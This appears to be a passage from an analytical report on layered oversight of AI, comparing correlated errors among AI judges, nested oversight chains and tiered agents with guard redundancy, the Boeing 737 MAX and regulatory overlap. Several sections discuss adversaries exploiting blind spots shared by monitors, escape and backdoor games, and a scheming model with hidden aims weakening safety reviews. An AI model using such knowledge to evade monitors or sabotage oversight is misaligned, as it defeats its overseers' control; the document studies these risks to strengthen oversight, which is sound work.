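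Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. They tested pairs drawn from 15 openly available models, using classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would learn more from testing its own pair of overseers than from knowing who made them.

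Mistakes that both overseers miss are hard to find because when the overseers agree, nobody has a reason to look further. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial remedy that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A company can ask both overseers about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both overseers accept both claims, they must both be wrong about one of them. The test can't catch overseers that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

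Larger panels add less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into a number of effectively independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

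k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For nine judges this gives about 2.2. However many judges join, the number can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about one time in eleven. Kohli tested whether question difficulty, measured by disagreement among the 100 people, explained the panel's shortfall, and found that it accounted for only about 7%. In about half of the errors on the questions that all nine got wrong, a model labeled as a contradiction something that most people did not.

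The average correlation between pairs can also hide how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no statistic about pairs can determine the group's failure rate when there are three or more models.

| Kind of attack | Who misses it in case 1 | Who misses it in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Monitor, safety team and evaluator | Nobody |
| B | Monitor | Monitor and safety team |
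| C | Safety team | Monitor and evaluator |
| D | Evaluator | Safety team and evaluator |

In both cases, each overseer misses half of all attacks and each pair jointly misses a quarter, the same rates as if their errors were independent. But a quarter of attacks get past all three overseers in case 1, and none do in case 2.

Chen then tested 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the strongest available in mid-2026, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. The gap widened as the group of models grew, which the common-cause formula for stacked layers predicts. But 17 is a small number of cases, and errors in the automatic grading could account for some of them.

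Chen also found that at least one model was right on each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, but all of the models failed on ten of the same questions when they had to write their own answers. A large group of models will usually include one that guesses correctly from a short list, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often overseers fail together on open-ended work such as reviewing a program.

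### Chains of AI overseers

Adding more layers of AI supervisors doesn't remove shared errors. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that supervising models are built in the same way as the models they watch and can inherit their biases, so several supervisors may fail together. The paper recommends giving supervisors different evidence and separate authority, but it reports no experiments.

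Some researchers still hope to use a hierarchy of AIs because future models may be too capable for people to check. In *nested scalable oversight*, the process goes as follows:

1. People start with a model they trust.
2. That model oversees a somewhat stronger one.
3. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of one that is stronger still.
4. The process continues until it reaches the model that people want to use.

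This arrangement may look like a stack of layers, but it works like a chain. If one step fails, an untrustworthy model becomes the overseer at the next step. The whole process succeeds only if every step does, so with independent steps its chance of success is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 59% of the time. By contrast, if five independent overseers watch the same model and each misses 10% of problems, all five will miss only one problem in 100,000.

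The reason for taking several steps is that each overseer then faces a smaller gap in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated whether this is worth the extra chances to fail. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to defeat an opponent, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is E₁ and the opponent's is E₂, the overseer wins with probability

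1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

An overseer wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues then estimated how skill in each role of each game rises with a model's general ability. They used these estimates to calculate how well a chain with the best number of steps would do if the final model were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

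| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Success generally becomes less likely as the gap grows.

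The best number of steps depends on whether the overseer or its opponent gains more from general ability. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, overseers gain more, so more steps help as the gap in ability widens. If the opponent has the advantage even when the two are equally able, a single step is best, because each extra step adds a contest that the overseer will probably lose. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for some gaps, but a single step is best for large ones.

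Engels and colleagues calculated these chances from single games and did not run a whole chain. The models were only playing roles and were much less capable than today's. The figures are therefore poor predictions for a real system, but the multiplication applies to any chain in which every step has to work.

In a chain, where every step must succeed, independence between steps makes failure more likely. If the five steps in the earlier example always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 90% of the time instead of 59%. Extra overseers can help by making each step more reliable. With two independent overseers at every step, either of which could catch a problem, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the chain 95% of the time. But the overseers at each step would need different weaknesses, and the studies of panels suggest this is hard to arrange.

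### Tiers that pass cases upwards

Another kind of hierarchy sends only some cases to the higher levels. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built one for healthcare in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, where AI agents in three tiers play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each agent rates the risk in a case, states its confidence, explains its reasoning and says whether the case should go to the next tier. If any agent says it should, the tier above can accept the case or send it back with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and decides, so it could be a single point of failure.

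The tiered system did better than other methods on four of five safety benchmarks. When every method used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was right on 62.0% of cases in a test of medical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care), compared with 57.1% for the next best methods and 53.2% for the model on its own. On two other benchmarks it led by only about one percentage point, within the reported margins of error. Simple majority voting did worse than the model on its own on three of the five benchmarks. Since adding agents did not reliably help, the gains probably came from how the agents worked together.

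The tiered design improved safety by over 3.2% compared with a fixed single tier. Removing the lowest tier reduced safety the most, and placing the strongest models in the early tiers worked better than other arrangements. This is probably because higher tiers can't correct mistakes in cases that never reach them. If the first tier recognises and passes on 80% of dangerous cases, even perfect higher tiers can't raise the share caught above 80%.

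The same limit applies to human reviewers. The agents often asked for a clinician when they were confident that a case was risky, rather than when they were unsure. A dangerous case that looked harmless to the first tier might therefore reach neither a specialist agent nor a clinician. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%.

### Adversaries who look for shared weaknesses

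The studies of shared errors mostly used questions that weren't written to deceive the models. An intelligent adversary would search for weaknesses the layers share, and could make the layers fail together even if they would rarely do so by accident. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of attack and all the layers miss the same five. If attacks are chosen at random, 0.5% of them succeed. If an adversary knows one of those five and keeps using it, nearly all of its attacks succeed, although the average correlation between the layers' errors hasn't changed.

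This is a strong objection to using average correlation as a measure of security, but it doesn't make diversity useless. An adversary first has to find a weakness that all the layers share, and each failed attempt may give it away. Let s be the chance that an attempt gets past every layer, and d the chance that a failed attempt leads the company to shut the attacker out. If the attacker can keep trying and learns nothing from failure, its chance of eventually succeeding is

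s / (s + d − sd)

If s is 10% and d is 20%, the attacker eventually succeeds 36% of the time. Adding different layers that reduce s to 1% lowers this to 5%. If those layers also raise d to 50%, it falls to 2%. But if failed attempts have no consequences, d is zero and the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. The layers also help less against an adversary that learns from its failures or can practise where the company can't see.

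Some evidence suggests that a second overseer helps with detection. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the second overseer rejected about two-fifths of the false claims that the more accurate overseer had accepted. Such disagreements help only if someone investigates them. The claims were not deliberate attacks, so a company that fears an adversary also needs testers who try to defeat all its layers together.

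Some of what the layers share may be getting less reliable. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the British government's AI Security Institute, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning about what to do. If the company's monitor, safety team and evaluator all depend on that text, they will become less effective when it reveals less. An overseer that watches the hospital's network for signs of a break-in would still have evidence.

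## Reliance: how overseers behave when others are also watching

Unlike aircraft engines, people often work differently when others are doing the same job. An inspector who knows that a colleague will check the same work may look less closely, and a manager who knows about both inspectors may take bigger risks. The calculations for stacked layers leave out these reactions because they assume that an overseer's error rate stays the same when another overseer is added.

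### Why extra guards can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear power plants, weapons facilities and storage sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that the extra guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons: hidden common-mode errors, social shirking and overcompensation.

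A *hidden common-mode error* is a fault, introduced by an extra part, that can disable all the others. Sagan's engineering example, like Downer's, is an extra aircraft engine that may destroy the whole plane. At a nuclear plant, the equivalent is a guard who secretly works for terrorists. If each recruit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a traitor, a force of ten has about a 1% chance of including at least one, and a force of fifty about 5%.

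AI companies face a similar problem when they use AI as an overseer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk, the risk that its models act against their makers' intentions. Claude may notice mistakes that people overlook. But if Claude had hidden aims of its own, its approval would be worthless, and any power it held as a reviewer would be dangerous. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a related danger at Google, where a model in use today could weaken the company's safety systems and leave an opening that a later model could exploit.

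*Social shirking* happens when people put in less effort because they expect others to do the job. Sagan argued that it occurs even in elite military units. Psychologists have found the same tendency among bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Each may also take the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed. It crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, though a smaller group might have missed the switches too.

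In the running example, the safety team might spend less time on hospital attacks because the monitor should catch them, while the engineers who set up the monitor might assume the safety team has already tested for them. The monitor is a program, so it won't become less careful because there are other checks, but the people who decide how strict it is may. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case list over-reliance on AI as one way an organisation's defences could gradually weaken, even if no model intends harm.

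*Overcompensation* means using up a gain in safety by taking more risk. Sagan worried that officials who felt well protected would run more dangerous facilities, or use existing ones more heavily. Norman compares this to drivers who go faster once they have seat belts. An AI company does the same when it releases a more capable model because a monitor is in place. This can be a reasonable choice, since one purpose of a safeguard is to let people do useful things that would otherwise be too risky. It becomes dangerous when the safeguard is weaker than the company believes. For example, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on some of its contractors' traffic. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company did not notice the gap at the time and later had to revise an earlier risk rating.

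Norman adds that the most dedicated workers often defeat safeguards to get their work done, a problem Sagan did not list. They prop open locked doors and write down long passwords. Every new overseer who slows people down gives them another reason to look for a workaround, so false blocks can eventually lead to misses.

### How many guards are too many?

Sagan illustrated social shirking with a simple calculation. One guard working alone is 75% effective. Each guard who joins takes 15 percentage points from the effectiveness of every guard, so two guards are each 60% effective, three are each 45% effective, and so on. If e is the effectiveness of each guard and n is the number of guards, the effectiveness of the whole force is

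1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, accepted that guards affect one another but questioned the numbers. He changed one assumption, so that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95 in a milder version, instead of subtracting 15 points.

| Guards | Total if nobody shirks | Total if each addition subtracts 15 points | Total if each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Total if each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
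|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 99.98% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, the force is most effective with two guards and useless with six. With a multiplier of 0.85, effectiveness peaks at just under 92% with five guards, then declines slowly to about 85% with ten. With a multiplier of 0.95, effectiveness keeps rising until the force is much larger.

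Bunn thought multiplication more plausible because many facilities worldwide have large guard forces, which suggests that experienced people don't expect effectiveness to collapse after a handful of guards. This is weak evidence, since Sagan warned that officials might be wrong about this very question. But it is hard to believe that six guards would do nothing. Bunn's main point was that nobody had public data on how effectiveness changes as guards are added, and that the pattern might differ between facilities and between countries.

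The curve could even rise at first. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to lose. A larger force might give them a reason to stay and fight. Bunn sketched a case in which a lone guard is only 10% effective and each guard added, up to the tenth, makes every guard 1.2 times as effective. Nine guards are then each 43% effective, and together they are almost certain to succeed.

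Bunn also warned that a plant rushing to add guards may shorten training, do fewer background checks or make its existing guards work longer hours. Interviews suggested that some American plants had done so after 2001. An AI company that quickly doubles the number of people reviewing its model's work could make the same mistakes.

If one overseer working alone misses a share m of attacks, two equally good overseers whose misses are independent will do worse together only if shirking raises each one's miss rate above √m. For example, if two overseers that would each miss 10% of attacks alone both relaxed until they missed 30%, the pair would still miss only 9%. Shirking that much would waste most of the benefit of adding a second overseer, but the pair would still do slightly better than one overseer alone. If the two also share blind spots, less shirking is enough to cancel the benefit.

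Larger groups can also use rules that smaller ones can't. With enough guards, a plant can require two people to be present for any task in which one traitor could cause a catastrophe. Bunn notes that this rule is routine in handling nuclear weapons, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards work in threes. This weakens Sagan's argument about traitors, because adding guards makes it more likely that one is a traitor but can also make each traitor less dangerous. A single traitor is a serious threat when five guards face three attackers, but may hardly matter when there are twenty guards. In the running example, the company could require two people to approve any change to the monitor's settings. The second person adds protection only by actually checking the change, and approving it out of habit would be another case of shirking.

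Bunn proposed settling the question with data from the mock attacks that American plants already used to test their guards. But the guards knew when a test was taking place, so they were unlikely to shirk during it. An AI company could get more realistic results by mixing harmless imitation attacks into ordinary work without warning its reviewers. It could then compare how many they catch when they believe a monitor has already screened the work with how many they catch when they believe it hasn't.

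### The incentive to rely on others

In Sagan's and Bunn's calculations, the amount of shirking is simply an assumption. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, worked out how much people would shirk if each weighed the cost of effort against the risk of punishment. Several people watch the same system for errors. An error causes a crash only if all of them miss it, and a crash brings the same punishment for everyone. Each person chooses a personal miss rate, mᵢ, that makes this total as small as possible:

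p × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ × B + c(mᵢ)

Here p is the chance that there is an error, B is the punishment, and c(mᵢ) is the effort needed to keep one's own misses as low as mᵢ. When another person joins, a crash becomes less likely if everyone keeps up the same effort. Everyone then has less to gain from being careful, so everyone relaxes a little.

Whether the system still becomes safer depends on how sharply the required effort rises as a person tries to eliminate the last few misses. Suppose that missing only a fraction m of errors takes effort proportional to 1/m − 1, and that someone working alone would choose to miss 10%. With two people, each would miss about 22%, and with three, each would miss about 32%. The share of errors that everyone misses would still fall, from 10% to 4.6% and then to 3.2%, but if nobody relaxed it would fall to 1% and then 0.1%.

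If the cost is instead proportional to −log m, the share that everyone misses stays the same as more people join. The employer pays for more monitors, but each works less hard, which cancels the benefit. Cheng's general result is that adding people reduces the risk of a crash only if the cost of a further small reduction in misses rises by more than 1% for each 1% fall in the miss rate. If it rises more slowly, adding people increases the risk.

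The result depends on everyone being punished equally for a shared failure. An employer that also tests each person on planted errors, and rewards or penalises them for their own results, gives them a reason to stay alert whoever else is watching. A company that judges its safety team only by whether a disaster happens gives the team little reason to stay alert, because disasters are rare and the team can blame several other overseers when one happens.

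Overseers may also disagree with the person they work for. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled a politician who decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies choose their own policies or levels of effort, and may want a different policy from the politician. Ting found that a second agency can help when the agencies' aims differ from the politician's. It helps less if even one agency wants roughly what the politician wants, and several agencies may then achieve less than one because each leaves the effort to the others. A second agency may also be unnecessary if the politician can take the task away from the first.

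For AI, this means a government that wants strict testing has more reason to add an evaluator when its regulator is too close to the industry than when the regulator shares the government's aims. Ting's model therefore conflicts with the common instinct to add support to an overseer that is already doing well.

### What happens over time

Officials usually hire more guards when they feel unsafe, and the new guards then affect how safe the site is. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated this process to test Sagan's three hypotheses. An earlier version of the study started with eight guards where ten were needed. The simulated officials noticed changes in security after a delay and hired in proportion to the shortfall they perceived. When guards had no effect on one another, security rose to the desired level.

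The simulation supported Sagan's argument about common-mode errors. The managers could properly supervise only ten guards, and beyond that infiltration became much more likely. Security improved at first but fell before it reached the target. Officials responded by hiring more guards, which let in more infiltrators and made security worse.

Shirking alone made the system inefficient but did not make it backfire in the long run. Under the simulation's assumptions, twelve guards who relied on one another were worth only 8.4 fully effective ones, but twenty were worth eleven, so hiring could still solve the problem at a much higher cost. This result depends partly on the assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, whereas in Sagan's calculation it falls to zero. Shirking did more damage when combined with infiltration, because officials had to hire more guards to make up for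 the lost effort.

Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself either. As officials felt safer, they opened additional risky facilities, and the numbers of guards and facilities grew together. But this growth eventually brought the system to the size at which infiltration got out of control. This took longer when the terrorists were weak at the start, but it still happened.

When the managers' ability to supervise guards grew along with the guard force, security stayed close to the target. The corresponding remedy for a company adding AI monitors or outside evaluators is to expand vetting, access controls and checks on the overseers at the same rate. The simulation can't show how large these effects are in practice, because Ghaffarzadegan chose the numbers rather than measuring them. It is also uncertain whether more guards count as redundancy in the engineering sense. Ghaffarzadegan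 cites George Apostolakis's objection that one guard, unlike a backup engine, can't necessarily do the whole job alone.

### Relying on others for information: the Boeing 737 MAX

An overseer can work as hard as ever and still fail because it depends on another layer for its information. In tiered systems of AI agents, the higher tiers can't correct cases that never reach them. Regulators face the same problem, and the organisation deciding what to pass on to them may also have an interest in the result.

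Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, which made that sensor a single point of failure.

Several layers of oversight were meant to catch this. Boeing's engineers assessed the risks. Other Boeing employees, authorised by the FAA to act on its behalf, then approved much of the design. The FAA supervised these employees and kept some decisions for itself. Regulators in other countries reviewed the FAA's work before letting the aircraft fly.

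Boeing first designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at high speed. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and increased the limit to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in June 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not.

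An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for checking it were adequate. In September 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that a test pilot in a 2012 Boeing simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would react much faster. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

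The employees who acted for the FAA were in a difficult position because Boeing paid them. In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. The FAA's oversight of these employees did not solve this problem, because the FAA relied on them to report what was wrong.

Delegation has advantages. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any outsider, and the FAA could not check every part of every design. Removing the employees who act for the FAA would have left it with less information. The mistake was to treat the FAA's approval as a separate barrier when so much of it rested on what Boeing chose to report. Foreign regulators that relied on the FAA had the same weakness. They were more useful after the second crash, when China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. By then they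 had their own evidence, two similar crashes less than five months apart.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In AI, outside reviewers have recently tried several levels of access. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. One of those risks is that AI could take over or greatly accelerate AI research, and models might then improve faster than anyone could check them.

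Reviewers who see only a company's finished argument can still find faults in its reasoning. Six people spent about one day a week for three months on the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case, with little contact with the company. DeepMind had argued that an AI would need exceptional skill at acting in secret to cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers without any secrecy. But they had no access to the documents in which DeepMind identified hazards or measured risks, and they couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) also relied only on a company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it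 made no redactions and METR kept its conclusions.

Reviewers with more access can find a different kind of mistake. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to show much. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A second reviewer who just repeated Anthropic's reasoning would have reached the same conclusion without noticing how weak Anthropic's evidence was.

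From August to October 2026, METR went much further. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

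METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI's help with research, but called this estimate very uncertain.

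The work also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the public version of its risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, although the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was literally correct but understated the acceleration, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible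 that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This is good evidence for a second layer with deep access. No one outside the company could have found the difference by reading the public report more carefully. Knowing that METR will read the private version may also make Anthropic more careful about the public one. One overseer could then improve another's behaviour rather than weaken it.

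But the public can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing the details might increase the risk METR was studying. METR was allowed to say where a redaction mattered and to describe in general terms what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says readers still have to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

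METR in turn depended on Anthropic. It worked from the company's records and interviews, and it neither tested the unreleased models nor asked to, as Brinsa reports. An error in those records could therefore have misled both organisations. In one comparison, METR relied less on Anthropic alone by including models from all developers, and the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier progress had looked slower than it was or its models were less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

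Anthropic could also decline requests, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Like the Boeing employees, an evaluator in this position has a reason to be cautious even if nobody threatens it, although METR does not depend on Anthropic for pay.

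Timing limited the benefit as well. METR published its view of the July models in November, after Anthropic had moved on to newer ones. A late review can correct the public record and improve the next report, but it can't stop a model that people are already using.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress should demand the full report. Legislators could then see the evidence without Anthropic's consent and without giving it to rival companies, but they would still need people able to interpret it. If they relied on METR's interpretation, they would add legal power to the oversight but not a second, independent assessment of the evidence.

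## Overlap, gap and conflict between authorities

A public authority has only the powers that the law gives it, whereas a company can give its safety team any task. Most large problems fall to several authorities, whose powers may overlap, conflict or leave part of the problem uncovered. These faults need different remedies, but governments often respond to each by merging the agencies.

### Six ways for divided authority to fail

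- *Duplication:* two or more authorities do the same job on the same matter. Camacho and Glicksman (2014), in *Functional Government in 3-D*, cite a count of fourteen American federal agencies that ran sixteen programmes to teach people about personal finance.
- *Gap in legal power:* no authority has the power to act. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, describe a system of American financial regulation that gave each regulator its own sector and left some financial firms that were not banks with no regulator at all.
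- *Gap from waiting:* at least one authority could act, but each leaves the problem to another. Before 2010, seven federal agencies shared the job of protecting consumers of financial services in the United States. Camacho and Glicksman link this arrangement to diffuse responsibility and lax enforcement.
- *Different readings:* authorities apply the same rule in different ways. American and European regulators did this with a rule on aircraft wiring, and Boeing ended up with two designs of its 747-400.
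- *Incompatible demands:* obeying one authority means disobeying another. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get records from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. In 2006 Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken data protection law by handing them over.
- *Rival claims:* two authorities each claim the power to decide. One American agency regulates futures and another regulates securities such as shares. Both claimed power over futures contracts on securities.

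Two rules can differ without being incompatible. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, distinguishes conflict, where obeying one rule makes it impossible to obey another, from overlap, where requirements repeat each other. The US limits on methylene chloride, an industrial solvent, overlap. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits it to 2 parts per million in workplace air, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allows 25. Randy Rabinowitz of the OSH Law Project points out in Bloomberg Government's *Debate Swirls Over Agency Oversight of Workplace Chemical Safety* that a company meeting the EPA's limit also meets OSHA's. SWIFT could not satisfy both authorities by following the stricter rule, so the European Union and the United States had to negotiate an agreement, which took effect in 2010, to set terms for the data transfers.

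In the Boeing case that Downer describes, two regulators interpreted identically worded rules differently. Neither questioned the other's right to decide for its own territory, and no higher body could choose between their readings. Either one reading was safer and passengers on the other version had less protection, or both were equally safe and Boeing paid for a redesign that added no protection. Bank examiners face the same difficulty within a single country, and researchers have measured their disagreements.

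Rules meant to prevent agencies from duplicating each other's work can leave gaps in protection. American workplace safety law bars OSHA from regulating working conditions over which another federal agency exercises its own safety powers. *Interagency Pesticide Regulation* (1989) warned that the mere existence of the EPA's pesticide rules might therefore stop OSHA from protecting farmworkers, even if those rules were inadequate. The Supreme Court narrowed the exclusion in 2002, in a case that followed a fatal explosion on a drilling barge. As Mondaq's *OSH Law Primer, Part XVII* explains, OSHA is now excluded only if the other agency has used its power over the specific conditions. The ruling helps workers when the other agency has done nothing, but not when it has acted and done too little.

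### Three separate choices

In 2012 President Obama proposed merging six American agencies for business and trade into one department. The White House complained that the agencies duplicated one another's work and that small firms found them hard to deal with. Camacho and Glicksman use the plan, which never came to a vote, to show how easily reformers confuse three choices:

1. Authority can be *centralised* in one body or *decentralised* among several. The several bodies may be national and local governments, or agencies of the same government.
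2. If there are several bodies, their powers can be *overlapping* or *distinct*.
3. The bodies can *coordinate* their work or act *independently*.

The complaints were about overlap and poor coordination, but the plan changed only the degree of centralisation. The new department would have had separate divisions for small business and for statistics, and both might have collected figures on small firms. Congress could have reduced duplication without a merger by giving each agency a distinct task. It could also have kept the tasks unchanged and required the agencies to work together.

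"Independent" here means only that authorities act without consulting one another. It doesn't imply, as it would in reliability engineering, that their failures are unrelated.

Camacho and Glicksman also separate an authority's subject from its *function*, meaning the kind of work it does. Two authorities overlap, in their sense, only if they perform the same function on the same subject. Since 2002, for example, one American agency has handled applications for asylum and citizenship while another has enforced immigration law. Both deal with immigration, but their powers barely overlap.

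The best arrangement can therefore differ from one function to the next, even within a single programme. Camacho and Glicksman offer some tentative generalisations.

| Function | Arrangement they tend to favour | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research and distributing information | Centralised, or at least coordinated | Many scientific questions are the same everywhere, so repeating the work wastes money |
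| Monitoring local conditions | Decentralised but coordinated | Local staff notice problems that national figures hide |
| Planning | Decentralised, distinct and coordinated | Overlapping plans may contradict each other |
| Enforcement | Decentralised and independent, often overlapping | If one enforcer fails to act, another can |

Camacho and Glicksman are less definite about setting standards. Letting each region set its own allows useful experiments, but regions may also lower their standards to attract industry. Camacho and Glicksman base all of these judgements on legal and historical examples, and call for others to test them.

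American intelligence shows that authorities can need to coordinate on one function and stay independent on another. After 2001, new laws pushed agencies to share what they had collected, so that no warning would sit unnoticed in one agency's files. Several agencies still analysed the material separately, which made it less likely that they would all make the same mistake. This arrangement gets much of the benefit of both coordination and independence, but a false report in the shared pool can mislead every analyst who uses it, a weakness that Camacho and Glicksman don't discuss. Authorities therefore have a greater need for checks from outside the pool as they share more of their evidence.

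### What mergers leave unsolved

The Department of Homeland Security is the largest recent test of merging agencies. Congress created it in 2002 and, according to Freeman and Rossi, merged more than forty agencies into it. Disputes over who controls drug and immigration investigations continued, and government auditors warned that they could lead to duplicate investigations and even endanger officers. The department also absorbed the federal disaster agency, and several observers blame the department's preoccupation with terrorism for the weak response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

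Freeman and Rossi argue that a merger may simply turn a dispute between agencies into a dispute inside one. The officials still have different aims, and someone still has to make them share information. A merger can also destroy a useful separation. OSHA writes safety rules and enforces them, but a separate commission hears employers' appeals. If OSHA absorbed the commission, it would judge its own cases.

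When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it reduced one overlap between agencies and added to another. The bureau took over consumer protection powers from seven agencies, partly to end a damaging rivalry between two bank regulators. Both regulators depended on fees from the banks they supervised, and a bank could threaten to switch from one to the other, so each had a reason to be lenient. But the same law also gave the bureau a role in financial education, which brought the number of federal agencies doing that work to fourteen.

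Camacho and Glicksman think Congress might have done better to make the existing bank regulators coordinate. This example is less convincing than their others, because each regulator would have had a reason to break any agreement as long as it earned more by attracting the other's banks. Taking away the banks' choice of regulator removed that incentive.

Merging works best when two bodies need the same thing. Freeman and Rossi mention the American military and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which both provide health care and needed to modernise their electronic patient records. Auditors saw a chance to save money there without losing a useful check.

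### Why legislatures keep dividing authority

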